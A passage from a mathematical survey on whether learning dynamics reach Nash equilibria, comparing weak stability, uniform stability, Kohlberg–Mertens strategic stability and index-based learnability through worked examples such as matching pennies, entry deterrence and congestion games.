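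Speed is a separate obstacle. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that no efficient method is known for computing a Nash equilibrium in general, and that there are strong reasons from complexity theory to expect that none exists. We therefore shouldn't expect simple learning rules to find an equilibrium quickly in general, because running such a rule would be an efficient way to compute one.

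### An equilibrium that learning abandons

None of these theorems establishes how often play fails to reach an equilibrium. In *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, Viossat (2012) constructed games with a unique equilibrium that play fails to reach from almost every starting point, and every strategy used in that equilibrium dies out.

Viossat's games are symmetric, and a single population plays them against itself. The best-reply dynamics describe a population in which a small fraction of members at each moment switch to the best reply to the current mix. One of the games has these payoffs for the player who chooses the row:

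| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 | 3 | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

Strategies 1 to 3 form a game of rock-paper-scissors, and so do strategies 4 to 6. The only Nash equilibrium mixes strategies 1 to 3 equally. Against that mixture, strategies 1 to 3 each earn $-\tfrac23$ and strategies 4 to 6 each earn $-\tfrac53$.

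Suppose the population starts near this equilibrium but not at it. It moves towards strategy 1, then 2, then 3, then 1 again. Because losses are larger than wins, the cycle approaches a triangle around the equilibrium instead of converging to it. At one corner of the triangle, the shares of the three strategies are $\tfrac1{13}$, $\tfrac3{13}$ and $\tfrac9{13}$. There strategy 4 earns $\tfrac{11}{13}$, while none of the first three earns more than 0. Before the population reaches that corner, strategy 4 becomes the best reply, and the population starts to cycle among 4, 5 and 6.

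The population never returns. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn −1 against any mixture of 4, 5 and 6, but at each point of the new cycle the best of 4, 5 and 6 earns about 0. An equal mixture of 4, 5 and 6 is not an equilibrium because it earns only $-\tfrac43$ against itself, but the population stays away from that mixture, so the shares of strategies 1 to 3 shrink exponentially.

The same result holds in every symmetric game with nearly the same payoffs. The unique equilibrium still uses only the first three strategies, and the best-reply dynamics still eliminate them from almost every starting point. Viossat proved the same kind of elimination for the replicator dynamics in one game with seven strategies. This can happen only if the equilibrium is mixed, because a unique pure equilibrium in a two-player game is strict and therefore attracts nearby play.

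### Uniform stability

In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, Geelon So and Yi-An Ma argue that some mixed equilibria can be learned. They observe that simple uncoupled rules approach mixed equilibria in certain games, notably two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium passes their test as long as no reasonable way of seeking higher payoffs drives players away from it at an exponential rate.

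The test uses the game Jacobian $J$. Its block for players $n$ and $m$ contains the second derivatives of $n$'s payoff with respect to $n$'s own probabilities and $m$'s, so it measures how $m$'s behaviour affects $n$'s incentives. The blocks with $n=m$ are again zero. Players who improve their payoffs need not move in the steepest direction. Any direction in which player $n$'s payoff rises equals $H_n^{-1}$ times the gradient, for some positive definite matrix $H_n$. A mixed equilibrium is uniformly stable if, for every choice of these matrices, all the eigenvalues of

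$$H^{-1}J,\qquad H=\operatorname{diag}(H_1,\dots,H_N),$$

have real part zero. The trace is zero whatever $H$ is, so a negative real part anywhere would mean a positive one elsewhere. If the condition holds at the equilibrium itself, the equilibrium is pointwise uniformly stable. If it also holds at every profile nearby, the equilibrium is locally uniformly stable.

In a two-by-two game, $H$ reduces to two positive numbers $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{M_AM_B/(h_1h_2)}$. The mixed equilibrium passes the test in matching pennies because $M_AM_B$ is negative, and fails in the coordination game because $M_AM_B$ is positive.

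The test has an economic meaning. So and Ma compare what each player earns after a joint deviation with what that player would have earned by keeping the equilibrium strategy while the others deviated. An equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no joint deviation makes the first payoff higher than the second for every player. They prove that every locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium has this property, at least for small deviations.

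With two players, the proof is short. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the players' deviations from equilibrium, and let $A$ and $B$ now stand for the two nonzero blocks of $J$. The players' gains are $w_1^{\top}Aw_2$ and $w_2^{\top}Bw_1$. Choose $H$ so that each player moves almost entirely along their own deviation. In the limit, the only eigenvalues that can differ from zero are

$$\pm\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}Aw_2)(w_2^{\top}Bw_1)}.$$

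Uniform stability requires these eigenvalues to have real part zero, so the product under the root cannot be positive and the players cannot both gain. For more players, So and Ma show that the determinants of certain submatrices of $-J$ are never negative. A classical theorem then implies that for any small joint deviation, at least one player does not gain.

The two-player formula also shows how restrictive the condition is. If the players' gains have opposite signs for every pair of deviations, then either $A$ or $B$ is zero, or $B$ is a negative multiple of $A^{\top}$. In the second case, the game is zero-sum once we rescale the payoffs and ignore the parts of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial studied games of this kind in 1978 and called them "strategically zero-sum". Many games meet the condition when each player mixes two strategies,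 because it then restricts only a sign, but a random payoff table meets it with probability zero when each player mixes three or more.

Strict equilibria have no such guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if neither betrayed the other, but mutual betrayal is a strict equilibrium and attracts nearby play.

### Convergence with smoothed best replies

So and Ma prove convergence for a rule in which players respond only approximately to payoffs. In each round, a player computes a smoothed best reply, which maximizes the expected payoff minus $\beta$ times a regularizer. The player then averages strategies, putting weight $1-\eta$ on the old strategy and $\eta$ on the smoothed reply. Strategies stop changing when every player is using their smoothed reply. Such a point is generally close to a Nash equilibrium but not exactly at one, which is how this rule avoids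 the zero trace.

With an entropy regularizer, the calculation for the two-by-two games is simple. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are $1-\eta\pm i\eta/\beta$. Their modulus is below 1 when

$$\eta<\frac{2\beta^2}{1+\beta^2},$$

so with $\beta=0.1$ any learning rate below about 0.0198 makes play spiral inward. In the coordination game, the eigenvalues are $1-\eta\pm\eta/(2\beta)$. When $\beta$ is less than $\tfrac12$, one of them is above 1 however small $\eta$ is.

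The general theorem covers games with a unique Nash equilibrium that is mixed and locally uniformly stable. For every suitable regularizer and every small $\beta$, nearby play converges to the smoothed equilibrium if $\eta$ is small enough. No player can gain more than order $\beta$ by deviating from that point, so it is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Since $\eta$ must be of order $\beta^2$, reaching it takes about $1/\beta^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and the error after $T$ rounds is of order $T^{-1/2}$. To get closer to a Nash equilibrium, players have to choose a smaller $\beta$ and learn more slowly.

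In the other direction, So and Ma prove that if a fully mixed equilibrium is not even pointwise uniformly stable, there is some regularizer with which this rule cannot be made to converge to it as $\beta$ shrinks. They conjecture that the same is true of almost all regularizers.

These results are compatible with the strict-only theorems. Follow the regularized leader adds up payoffs over the whole history, whereas smoothed best reply responds to current play and damps the circling by pulling players slightly towards the mixture that minimizes the regularizer in each round.

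### Rules with memory

One can also give players some memory. Toonsi and Shamma call a rule higher-order if players keep auxiliary quantities in addition to their current strategies, such as a forecast of payoffs. Suppose the players in matching pennies use the replicator dynamics but respond to each payoff plus $\gamma$ times its current rate of change. The eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium change from $\pm i$ to

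$$\frac{-\gamma\pm i}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

For any positive $\gamma$, play spirals into the equilibrium because each player anticipates where the other is heading and turns back sooner. Earlier researchers had used this kind of anticipation to learn the mixed equilibrium in Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample. Toonsi and Shamma conclude that the obstacle was the combination of uncoupled learning and lack of memory.

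Their main theorem covers every finite game with a fully mixed equilibrium at which $J$ is invertible. For each such equilibrium, some higher-order version of the replicator dynamics converges to it exponentially fast from nearby, and still does so if the payoffs change slightly. The proof treats learning as a control problem in which several controllers must stabilize a system, though each observes only part of it. The same approach works when players observe only their own realized payoffs, but then play converges only with positive probability, whereas Giannou and colleagues' criterion requires probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

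However, the rule has to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma describe two four-player games in which each player has the same payoff table in both games but may face a different opponent. In one game, player 1's payoff depends on player 2's choice, player 2's on player 3's, and so on in a circle. In the other, players 1 and 4 face each other, as do players 2 and 3. Each player has an even number of strategies, and both games have the same fully mixed equilibrium. The Jacobians of the learning process in the two games then differ by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs. If both equilibria attracted play exponentially fast, the determinants would have the same sign. Any higher-order uncoupled rule that learns the equilibrium in one game therefore fails to learn it in the other.

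Players can also reach some equilibria only by learning in an unreasonable way. In a two-by-two game where $M_AM_B$ is positive, such as the coordination game, the mixed equilibrium attracts play only if the players' auxiliary quantities are unstable on their own. Toonsi and Shamma give an example in which two such players converge to the half-and-half equilibrium. But if the first player instead faces constant payoffs of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, that player ends up choosing the action that pays 0. It is hard to call this learning, since a sensible rule should at least find the best reply when payoffs never change.

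Fully mixed equilibria of zero-sum games with an invertible $J$ do not have this problem, and neither do some fully mixed equilibria of coordination games. For example, in a variant of the three-strategy coordination game, ordinary anticipation leads to the fully mixed equilibrium, although only when play starts in a small region around it.

### Between strict and uniformly stable equilibria

Weak stability lies between the two standards. The two-player condition that $M_A$ and $M_B$ vanish extends to any number of players: an equilibrium is weakly stable exactly when $J$ is zero on the strategies in the supports. Strict equilibria meet this condition trivially. When $J$ is zero there, all the eigenvalues are zero for every $H$, so every weakly stable equilibrium is pointwise uniformly stable within its support. The converse is false, because the equilibrium of matching pennies is pointwise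 uniformly stable within its support but not weakly stable.

How much weak stability differs from pointwise uniform stability and from strictness depends on the game. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Agentic Markets* that a game with a symmetric Jacobian is a potential game. When $J$ is symmetric, all the eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$ are real, so they can all have real part zero only if $J$ is zero. Pointwise uniform stability and weak stability are therefore the same condition in a potential game. In a two-player game with random payoffs, there are no ties, and every weakly stable equilibrium is strict. Outside potential games, weak stability thus usually excludes the same mixed equilibria as the strict-only theorems, including the one in matching pennies that smoothed best replies can approach.

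Weakly stable mixed equilibria give little support to either side. If a two-player game has a fully mixed one, neither player's choice ever affects their own payoff. Play therefore never moves under the replicator dynamics, and the equilibrium neither attracts nor repels it. The noise in Giannou and colleagues' argument also disappears if players observe what every strategy would have earned, because those payoffs are always equal.

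With three players, the outcome can depend on the size of the disturbance. In the game that pays everyone 1 if the number of heads is odd, let $h_i$ be the amount by which player $i$'s probability of heads exceeds one half. Each player expects

$$\tfrac12+4h_1h_2h_3.$$

At the half-and-half equilibrium, $J$ is zero, but it is nonzero at most nearby profiles, and the equilibrium is only pointwise uniformly stable. It is also not strategically Pareto optimal, because all three players gain by leaning towards heads together. Under smoothed best replies with an entropy regularizer, a small common lean $h$ produces a reply that leans by about $h^2/\beta$. The lean therefore shrinks and play returns to the equilibrium if $h$ is smaller than $\beta$, but the lean grows if $h$ is somewhat larger. So the equilibrium is attracting for every small $\beta$, but its region of attraction shrinks in proportion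 to $\beta$.

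## Where weak stability and strategic stability disagree

A mixed equilibrium is weakly stable only if the game Jacobian $J$ is zero on the strategies in use. At a fully mixed equilibrium, $J$ is also the Jacobian of the indifference conditions that define the equilibrium, and the equilibrium is regular if that matrix is invertible. A zero matrix is not invertible, so no fully mixed equilibrium can be both regular and weakly stable. The same is true of mixed equilibria with unused strategies, because the argument applies to the smaller game without those strategies.

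In a generic game every equilibrium is regular and therefore survives small trembles and small payoff changes, but only the strict equilibria are weakly stable. All the weakly stable equilibria then pass the Kohlberg–Mertens tests, and so do the mixed ones. An equilibrium can be weakly stable and fail those tests only if the game has ties in its payoffs, which are common in game trees and in many textbook congestion games.

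### Robust equilibria that are not weakly stable

The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game survives trembles and payoff changes, but it is unstable under learning and not weakly stable. For example, suppose both players' payoffs at (T,L) rise from 2 to 2.1. The row player now expects $1+1.1y$ from T and $2-y$ from B, so the mixed equilibrium moves from one half to $x=y=1/2.1$, or about 0.476. The equilibrium still exists, but it puts less probability on T and L, the strategies whose payoffs rose. Players who were mixing half and half now earn more from T and L, so under the replicator dynamics they move away from the new mixed equilibrium and converge to (T,L).

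In matching pennies the players circle the mixed equilibrium without reaching it or escaping from it. The log-odds $A$ of choosing T change at the rate $4y-2$ and return to their old value after each full circle, so $y$ averages exactly one half over a circle. The same holds for $x$. Anyone who recorded only how often the players chose each strategy would conclude that they were in equilibrium. The equilibrium is not weakly stable, because the row player would prefer T to B if the column player settled on L, but the column player never settles on L for long when play circles.

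Matching pennies has no other equilibrium, so a game need not have a weakly stable equilibrium, whereas every finite game has a KM-stable set. Outside potential games, it is common for no weakly stable equilibrium to exist. If we draw the payoffs of a two-player game at random, the weakly stable equilibria are the strict ones. With two strategies each, there are none when the best replies form a cycle, which happens with probability $\tfrac18$. The row player's best reply depends on the column in half of that player's possible payoff tables, and for each of these, one in four patterns of the column player's best replies completes the cycle. With $n$ strategies each, a given cell is a strict equilibrium with probability $1/n^2$, so the expected number of strict equilibria is always 1. As $n$ grows, the probability of having none approaches $1/e$, about 37 per cent.

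Rock-paper-scissors has no weakly stable equilibrium either. It is one of the generic symmetric two-player games with three strategies in which the only symmetric equilibrium mixes all three. *Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference* (2024) sorts these games into six types. In every type, the mixed equilibrium by itself is the only symmetric stable set in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense. But it is never weakly stable, because a player's three payoffs against any given strategy of the opponent are all different.

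### Weakly stable equilibria that trembles remove

In the one-prize game, where only (T,L) has a nonzero payoff, the poor equilibrium (B,R) is weakly stable because it is pure. It is fragile because T, which is outside the support, ties with B.

Trembles break this tie, so (B,R) alone is not robust. The game's only other equilibrium, (T,L), is robust by itself, so the set containing both equilibria is not minimal. The only KM-stable set is therefore {(T,L)}.

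Learning also moves play away from (B,R) from every interior starting point, but slowly, because both eigenvalues at (B,R) are zero. If $x=y$, then $\dot x=x^2(1-x)$, and play that starts at $x=10^{-6}$ takes about a million units of time to reach $x=1/2$. A deviation of the same size from the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game takes only about 28 units to become large. Someone who observed play near (B,R) for a limited time might well conclude that it had settled there.

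The same thing happens in a congestion game that computer scientists use to show how bad equilibria can be. In the standard construction, by George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias, three players share six resources, $h_1,h_2,h_3$ and $g_1,g_2,g_3$, and the cost of a resource is the number of its users. Player $i$ can take a short route, $\{h_i,g_i\}$, or a long one, $\{g_{i+1},h_{i-1},h_{i+1}\}$, where the numbering wraps round from 3 to 1. If everyone takes the short route, each player has cost 2. If everyone takes the long route, each has cost $1+2+2=5$. A player who switches alone from the long route to the short one still has cost $3+2=5$, so the long routes form an equilibrium. The ratio of 5 to 2 is the largest possible price of anarchy for affine costs, measured by the sum of the players' costs.

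Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ takes the short route. Adding up the expected loads shows that the short route saves player $i$

$$2\,(x_{i-1}+x_{i+1}).$$

The saving is zero if both other players are certain to take the long route, and positive otherwise. The long route is therefore weakly dominated, and any tremble removes the bad equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, every $x_i$ rises to 1 from every interior start. Yet the bad equilibrium is weakly stable because it is pure. The price of anarchy is therefore still 2.5 over weakly stable equilibria, but it falls to 1 over KM-stable sets, which is also what learning players achieve.

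*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) studies this worst case for three players and describes the bad equilibrium as a mountain pass in the potential. Nearby paths slow almost to a stop before they turn towards the optimum. According to *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026), the same kind of tie occurs in every atomic congestion game that attains the worst-case ratio, with each player indifferent between their equilibrium action and the action they would take in an optimal allocation. Players who randomize when their options tie may therefore avoid the worst equilibria. In the example, if a single player sometimes takes the short route, that route becomes strictly better for the other two.

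In a game without a potential function, the only pure equilibrium can fail to attract learners. Bichler and colleagues give a two-player example in which that equilibrium is not strict, and players who follow the gradient of their own payoffs do not converge.

### When the evidence against a strategy disappears

In the examples so far, learners leave every equilibrium that trembles remove. This is not true of entry deterrence, a game in which an entrant decides whether to enter a market and an incumbent decides whether to share it or fight.

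| | Share | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

(Enter, Share) is a strict equilibrium. The entrant can also stay out in equilibrium if the incumbent shares with probability at most one half. Weak stability permits all the equilibria in which the entrant stays out, because only the incumbent randomizes. None of them belongs to a KM-stable set, because if the entrant sometimes enters by mistake, sharing is strictly better than fighting for the incumbent, and once the incumbent shares, entering is better for the entrant.

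Let $x$ be the probability of entry and $y$ the probability of sharing. The replicator equations are

$$\dot x=x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \dot y=2x\,y(1-y).$$

The incumbent always moves towards sharing, but at a speed proportional to $x$. If the entrant is giving up at the same time, the incumbent may have less and less reason to change. Dividing one equation by the other shows that

$$\frac{(1-x)^2}{y(1-y)}$$

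is constant along every path. The entrant ends up outside the market if $y$ starts below one half and this constant is above 4. For example, suppose the incumbent starts by sharing with probability 0.1. If the entrant starts by entering with probability 0.1, the constant is 9. Entry dies out, and the probability of sharing stops at about 0.127. If the entrant starts above 0.4, entry succeeds.

The boundary between the two outcomes is the curve $x=1-2\sqrt{y(1-y)}$ for $y<\tfrac12$. The area below it is

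$$\tfrac12-\tfrac{\pi}{8}\approx 0.107,$$

so about one start in nine leads to an outcome that Kohlberg and Mertens exclude. The game even has a potential, equal to the entrant's payoff. Each equilibrium in which the entrant stays out attracts only a curve of starts, with zero area, but together they attract a tenth of the square.

The difference comes from how long the mistakes last. In the theory of KM-stable sets, players best-reply exactly to small trembles, so even a tiny chance of entry rules out fighting. Under the replicator dynamics, a tiny chance of entry affects the incumbent only slightly, and it may vanish before the incumbent has learned to share. More generally, *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* notes that weakly dominated strategies can persist under these dynamics with any positive share of the population. Adding random shocks to the growth rates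 makes such strategies die out, under a suitable condition on the size of the shocks.

Giving the players momentum has a similar effect. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) studies rules in which payoffs change the speed of adjustment instead of setting it directly. Under these rules, if the players in entry deterrence start at rest, the incumbent abandons fighting even if entry dies out, because it keeps shifting towards sharing after entry has stopped. Only weakly dominated strategies are sure to disappear. A strategy that becomes weakly dominated after others are removed can survive, whereas Kohlberg and Mertens's iterated dominance requirement applies to it too.

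### An equilibrium that survives trembles but not payoff changes

The three-player heads-and-tails game gives another pattern. The algebra is simpler if each player chooses $+1$ or $-1$ and all three receive the product of their choices. This changes only the payoff scale, because the product is $+1$ when an odd number of players choose $+1$.

Let $m_i$ be player $i$'s mean choice, so that the probability of $+1$ is $(1+m_i)/2$. Player $i$ expects $m_jm_k$ from choosing $+1$ and $-m_jm_k$ from choosing $-1$. The replicator dynamics become

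$$\dot m_i=(1-m_i^2)\,m_jm_k.$$

If all three means are zero, the players are at the half-and-half equilibrium, which is weakly stable. Because it is fully mixed, it also survives every small tremble and is a KM-stable set by itself.

Now give each player a bonus of $e$ for choosing $+1$ and a penalty of $e$ for choosing $-1$, with $e$ positive. In any equilibrium near the old one, all three players would still randomize, so each would have to be indifferent:

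$$m_2m_3=-e,\qquad m_1m_3=-e,\qquad m_1m_2=-e.$$

Multiplying the three equations gives $(m_1m_2m_3)^2=-e^3$. A square cannot be negative, so no equilibrium remains nearby, however small the bonus. If $e$ is negative instead, there are two nearby equilibria, one with all three means equal to $\sqrt{-e}$ and one with all three equal to $-\sqrt{-e}$.

Trembles cannot have this effect, because fully mixed players can cancel them. The bonus changes a player's incentives directly, so the opponents would have to offset it by choosing means whose product is negative. Any two players can do this for the third, but the three pairs cannot all do it at once.

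The all-zero equilibrium belongs to a larger component. If two players have a mean of zero, the third player's mean can be anything, so the component consists of three lines that cross at the centre of the cube of profiles. The game's only other equilibria are four strict ones, where the product is $+1$. Each has index $+1$, so the component must have index $-3$, and every small payoff change therefore leaves at least one equilibrium near it. With a positive bonus, the equilibria near the component are $(1,-e,-e)$ and its two rearrangements, which lie near the ends of the lines, far from the centre. The centre is the only weakly stable point on the lines, because if the third player's mean is not zero and the first player settles on $+1$, the second player is no longer indifferent.

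The starting points that lead to the centre follow from a conserved quantity. Under the replicator dynamics,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(1-m_i^2)=-2\,m_1m_2m_3$$

for every player, so the difference between any two players' values of $\ln(1-m_i^2)$ never changes. At the centre these differences are zero. Only starts with $|m_1|=|m_2|=|m_3|$ can therefore reach it, and these form four lines with zero volume. Even on those lines, play approaches the centre only if the product of the means is negative. If the product is positive, play moves outward to a strict equilibrium.

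Up to a factor, $\ln(1-m_i^2)$ is the relative entropy between player $i$'s strategy and half-and-half mixing. Panageas and Piliouras use invariants of the same kind for networks of two-player coordination games in which the players form two groups and every link joins players from different groups. If the network has a fully mixed equilibrium, the difference between the two groups' total relative entropies from that equilibrium stays constant. The invariant in the product game is stronger because it holds for each pair of players.

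If the three means all differ in absolute value, play ends at a strict equilibrium. When the product of the means starts negative, the mean closest to zero changes sign. From $(-0.1,-0.11,-0.12)$, for example, all three means rise at first. Player 1's mean reaches zero first and crosses it, which makes the product positive. The other two means then fall again, and play goes to $(+1,-1,-1)$. Flipping the choices of any two players leaves the game unchanged, so each strict equilibrium attracts exactly a quarter of the starting points.

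### Different questions

In a potential game, a single equilibrium can attract a positive share of learners only if it is weakly stable. The one-prize game and the product game show that weak stability is not sufficient. It also does not guarantee robustness, because some weakly stable equilibria vanish under the smallest tremble or bonus.

Weak stability still serves its original purpose, which was to give Kleinberg and colleagues a condition that every stable rest point of learning in a congestion game must meet and that one could check from the payoffs. Panageas and Piliouras value the condition because checking it requires no eigenvalues and because it is sometimes enough to determine how well the players will do, as in the game with $n$ jobs and $n$ identical machines. When several equilibria meet the condition, one still has to compute their basins of attraction.

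Kohlberg and Mertens can be defended in a similar way. The theory of self-enforcing play takes an established way of playing as given. Hillas and Kohlberg regard theories in which a common expectation develops through long experience as a quite different approach. They also cite a theorem by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger: if two rational players know the game, know that both are rational and know each other's beliefs about what they will do, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

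On this view, the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game can describe two strangers who play once. Each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy, and each knows that the other thinks so. Neither has to randomize, and neither has a reason to change their mind. Repeated play would change these beliefs, because a player who saw the other choose L several times would start to expect it.

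This defence implies that robustness to trembles is no reason to expect players who meet repeatedly to settle on the mixed coordination equilibrium, and that two strangers need not doubt this equilibrium just because it is not weakly stable. In games without a potential, weak stability is also not linked to learning, so the lack of a weakly stable equilibrium in matching pennies is little guide to how people will play it.

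The table below lists each equilibrium separately, except in entry deterrence, where it treats all equilibria in which the entrant stays out as one set. The results in the last column are for the replicator dynamics and could differ under other rules, such as those with memory studied in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023).

| Game | Equilibrium | Weakly stable | Survives trembles | Survives payoff changes | Attracts a positive share of starts |
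|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | (T,L) or (B,R) | yes | yes | yes | yes, ½ each |
| Coordination | mixed | no | yes | yes | no |
| Matching pennies | mixed | no | yes | yes | no |
| One-prize | (T,L) | yes | yes | yes | yes, all interior starts |
| One-prize | (B,R) | yes | no | no | no |
| Three-player congestion | all take the long route | yes | no | no | no |
| Entry deterrence | entrant stays out | yes | no | no | yes, about 0.107 |
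| Three-player product | each strict equilibrium | yes | yes | yes | yes, ¼ each |
| Three-player product | all means zero | yes | yes | no | no |

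## Whether stability under learning implies stability under payoff changes

Most of the equilibria that attract learners in the examples so far are strict, so small payoff changes cannot remove them. The exception is entry deterrence, where about a tenth of starting points lead to equilibria in which the entrant stays out, but a small bonus to the incumbent can remove all of these equilibria. Several theorems establish when attraction under learning guarantees that a set of equilibria survives small payoff changes, which depends on how strongly the set attracts play and, less obviously, on its shape.

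### Attraction and the index

Swinkels (1993), in *Adjustment Dynamics and Rational Play in Games*, studied myopic adjustment dynamics, in which players adjust their strategies only in directions that do not lower their own payoffs against the others' current play. The class includes the replicator dynamics and simple models of imitation. Norman (2018), in *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, summarizes the main result as follows: if a set meets a certain topological condition and is asymptotically stable under some rule from a broad class, it contains a hyperstable set.

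Demichelis and Ritzberger (2000), in *From evolutionary to strategic stability*, used a number, the Euler characteristic, to express the role of shape. For a set built from points, edges and faces, it is the number of points minus edges plus faces, and so on with alternating signs. A single point has Euler characteristic 1, and so does a segment, which has two end points and one edge. A closed loop has Euler characteristic 0, and the surface of a cube has $8-12+6=2$.

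Their theorem, as McLennan states it, concerns rules under which each player's rate of change is a Lipschitz function of the current profile, which ensures that exactly one path leaves each starting point. The rule must keep play inside the space of mixed strategies, its rest points must be exactly the Nash equilibria, and for every player $i$ and profile $p$ it must satisfy

$$\sum_\gamma \dot p_{i\gamma}\,u_{i\gamma}(p)\ \ge\ 0.$$

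If a connected component of equilibria is asymptotically stable under at least one such rule, its index equals its Euler characteristic.

Under the replicator dynamics, the sum above is the variance of the payoffs that player $i$ gets from the different strategies, so it is never negative. These dynamics have rest points that are not equilibria, but the theorem still applies. Demichelis and Ritzberger showed that mixing in a tiny amount of a rule that George Brown and John von Neumann proposed in 1950 removes the extra rest points.

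The proof follows a small region around the component as play moves. After a short time, the only points of the region that have not moved are the equilibria, and their index is that of the component. After a long time, the whole region has moved close to the component. One can then deform the motion into a map that sends the region onto the component and keeps the component's points fixed. The index of such a map is the component's Euler characteristic. No fixed point crosses the edge of the region during these changes, so the component's index equals its Euler characteristic. The choice of rule does not matter, because a weighted average of two rules that meet the conditions also meets them, so one rule can be changed gradually into the other.

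An isolated equilibrium has Euler characteristic 1, so if it is asymptotically stable under a rule of this kind, its index is $+1$ and it survives every small payoff change. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game has index $-1$, so none of these rules can make it asymptotically stable.

Entry deterrence is consistent with the theorem. The equilibria in which the entrant stays out form a segment with Euler characteristic 1, but the segment's index is 0 because the game's other equilibrium is strict. The segment therefore cannot be asymptotically stable under any of these rules. Under the replicator dynamics, if the incumbent shares with probability just below one half and the entrant enters with small probability, the probability of sharing soon passes one half and entry then grows. Play converges to the segment from many starting points, but not from all those near it.

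Demichelis and Ritzberger also proved that an asymptotically stable component with a nonzero Euler characteristic contains a set that is strategically stable in Mertens's strong sense. If the Euler characteristic is zero, a slight change to the learning rule can remove every rest point near the component. Pahl and Pimienta (2025) prove in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* that in generic two-player game trees, a component is hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero. An asymptotically stable component in these games is therefore hyperstable exactly when its Euler characteristic is nonzero.

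McLennan therefore proposes, as a general principle, that economists should not expect to observe an isolated equilibrium unless its index is $+1$. McLennan finds this principle more compelling than refinements based on ideas about rationality, and argues that experiments on games and markets with several equilibria support it. The principle gives only a necessary condition, because some equilibria with index $+1$ are unstable.

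### Learnable equilibria

In 2003 Josef Hofbauer called an equilibrium learnable if at least one myopic adjustment dynamic makes it asymptotically stable. He stated that in generic two-player games, the learnable equilibria are exactly those with index $+1$. Du reports that Hofbauer's proof of the full claim never appeared. The theorem of Demichelis and Ritzberger implies that a learnable equilibrium has index $+1$. In June 2026 Du proved the converse for symmetric games in which a single population plays against itself.

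Let $A_{ij}$ be the payoff from strategy $i$ against strategy $j$, and suppose that an equilibrium uses all $n$ strategies. Near it, a vector $y$ records how far the shares of the first $n-1$ strategies are from their equilibrium values. The payoff advantages of these strategies over the last one are then $z=By$, where

$$B_{ij}=(A_{ij}-A_{in})-(A_{nj}-A_{nn}).$$

The index is $+1$ when $\det B$ has the sign of $(-1)^{n-1}$. Du looks for a rule of the form $\dot y=Mz$. Under such a rule, the population's payoff does not fall if $z^{\top}Mz\ge0$ for every $z$, and play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it if every eigenvalue of $MB$ has a negative real part.

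With three strategies, Du sets

$$M=\alpha\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\beta\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha>0.$$

The first part moves play in the direction of $z$, which raises the payoff. The second moves it at a right angle to $z$, which neither raises nor lowers the payoff, so $\beta$ can be as large as one likes. A two-by-two matrix attracts if its determinant is positive and its trace is negative. Here

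$$\det(MB)=(\alpha^2+\beta^2)\det B,\qquad \operatorname{tr}(MB)=\alpha(B_{11}+B_{22})+\beta(B_{12}-B_{21}).$$

Index $+1$ makes the determinant positive. If $B_{12}\ne B_{21}$, a large enough $\beta$ of the right sign makes the trace negative. In larger games, the index condition means $B$ has an even number of positive eigenvalues. Du pairs them and applies the same construction to each pair.

The claim can fail if $B_{12}=B_{21}$. In the coordination game that pays 2 for matching and 1 otherwise, with three strategies, the equal mixture has index $+1$ and

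$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is $4\alpha$ for every $\beta$, so the construction cannot work. No other rule in the class works either, because the game has a potential that never falls under a myopic adjustment dynamic and is higher at some profiles arbitrarily close to the equal mixture than at the mixture itself.

A small payoff change can make this equilibrium learnable. Suppose the first strategy earns an extra $e$ against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first. The equal mixture is still an equilibrium, but now $B_{12}-B_{21}=3e$ and the trace is $\alpha(4-2e)+3e\beta$. With $e=0.01$, the trace is negative if $\beta$ is below about $-133\alpha$. In these coordinates, play must then move at an angle of more than 89.5 degrees to $z$, so it gains almost no payoff as it spirals in. A population that learned this way would satisfy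 the definition, but few real populations are likely to do so.

Learnability requires much less than So and Ma's uniform stability, because an equilibrium is learnable if it is stable under one suitable learning rule, whereas uniform stability must hold for every way of seeking higher payoffs. In a generic two-player game, some mixed equilibria can also be learnable, although no mixed equilibrium is weakly stable.

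Roger Myerson's idea of a sustainable equilibrium leads to the same index condition without any learning rule. An equilibrium is sustainable if one can make it the game's only equilibrium by adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) proves that a regular equilibrium is sustainable if and only if its index is $+1$.

### A loop of equilibria with three machines

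The theorem of Demichelis and Ritzberger allows a set to attract learners without being stable under payoff changes if its Euler characteristic is zero. A simple congestion game has such a set. Two players each choose one of three identical machines, A, B and C. Each player's payoff is 2 minus the number of users on their machine, so it is 1 if they choose different machines and 0 if they share one.

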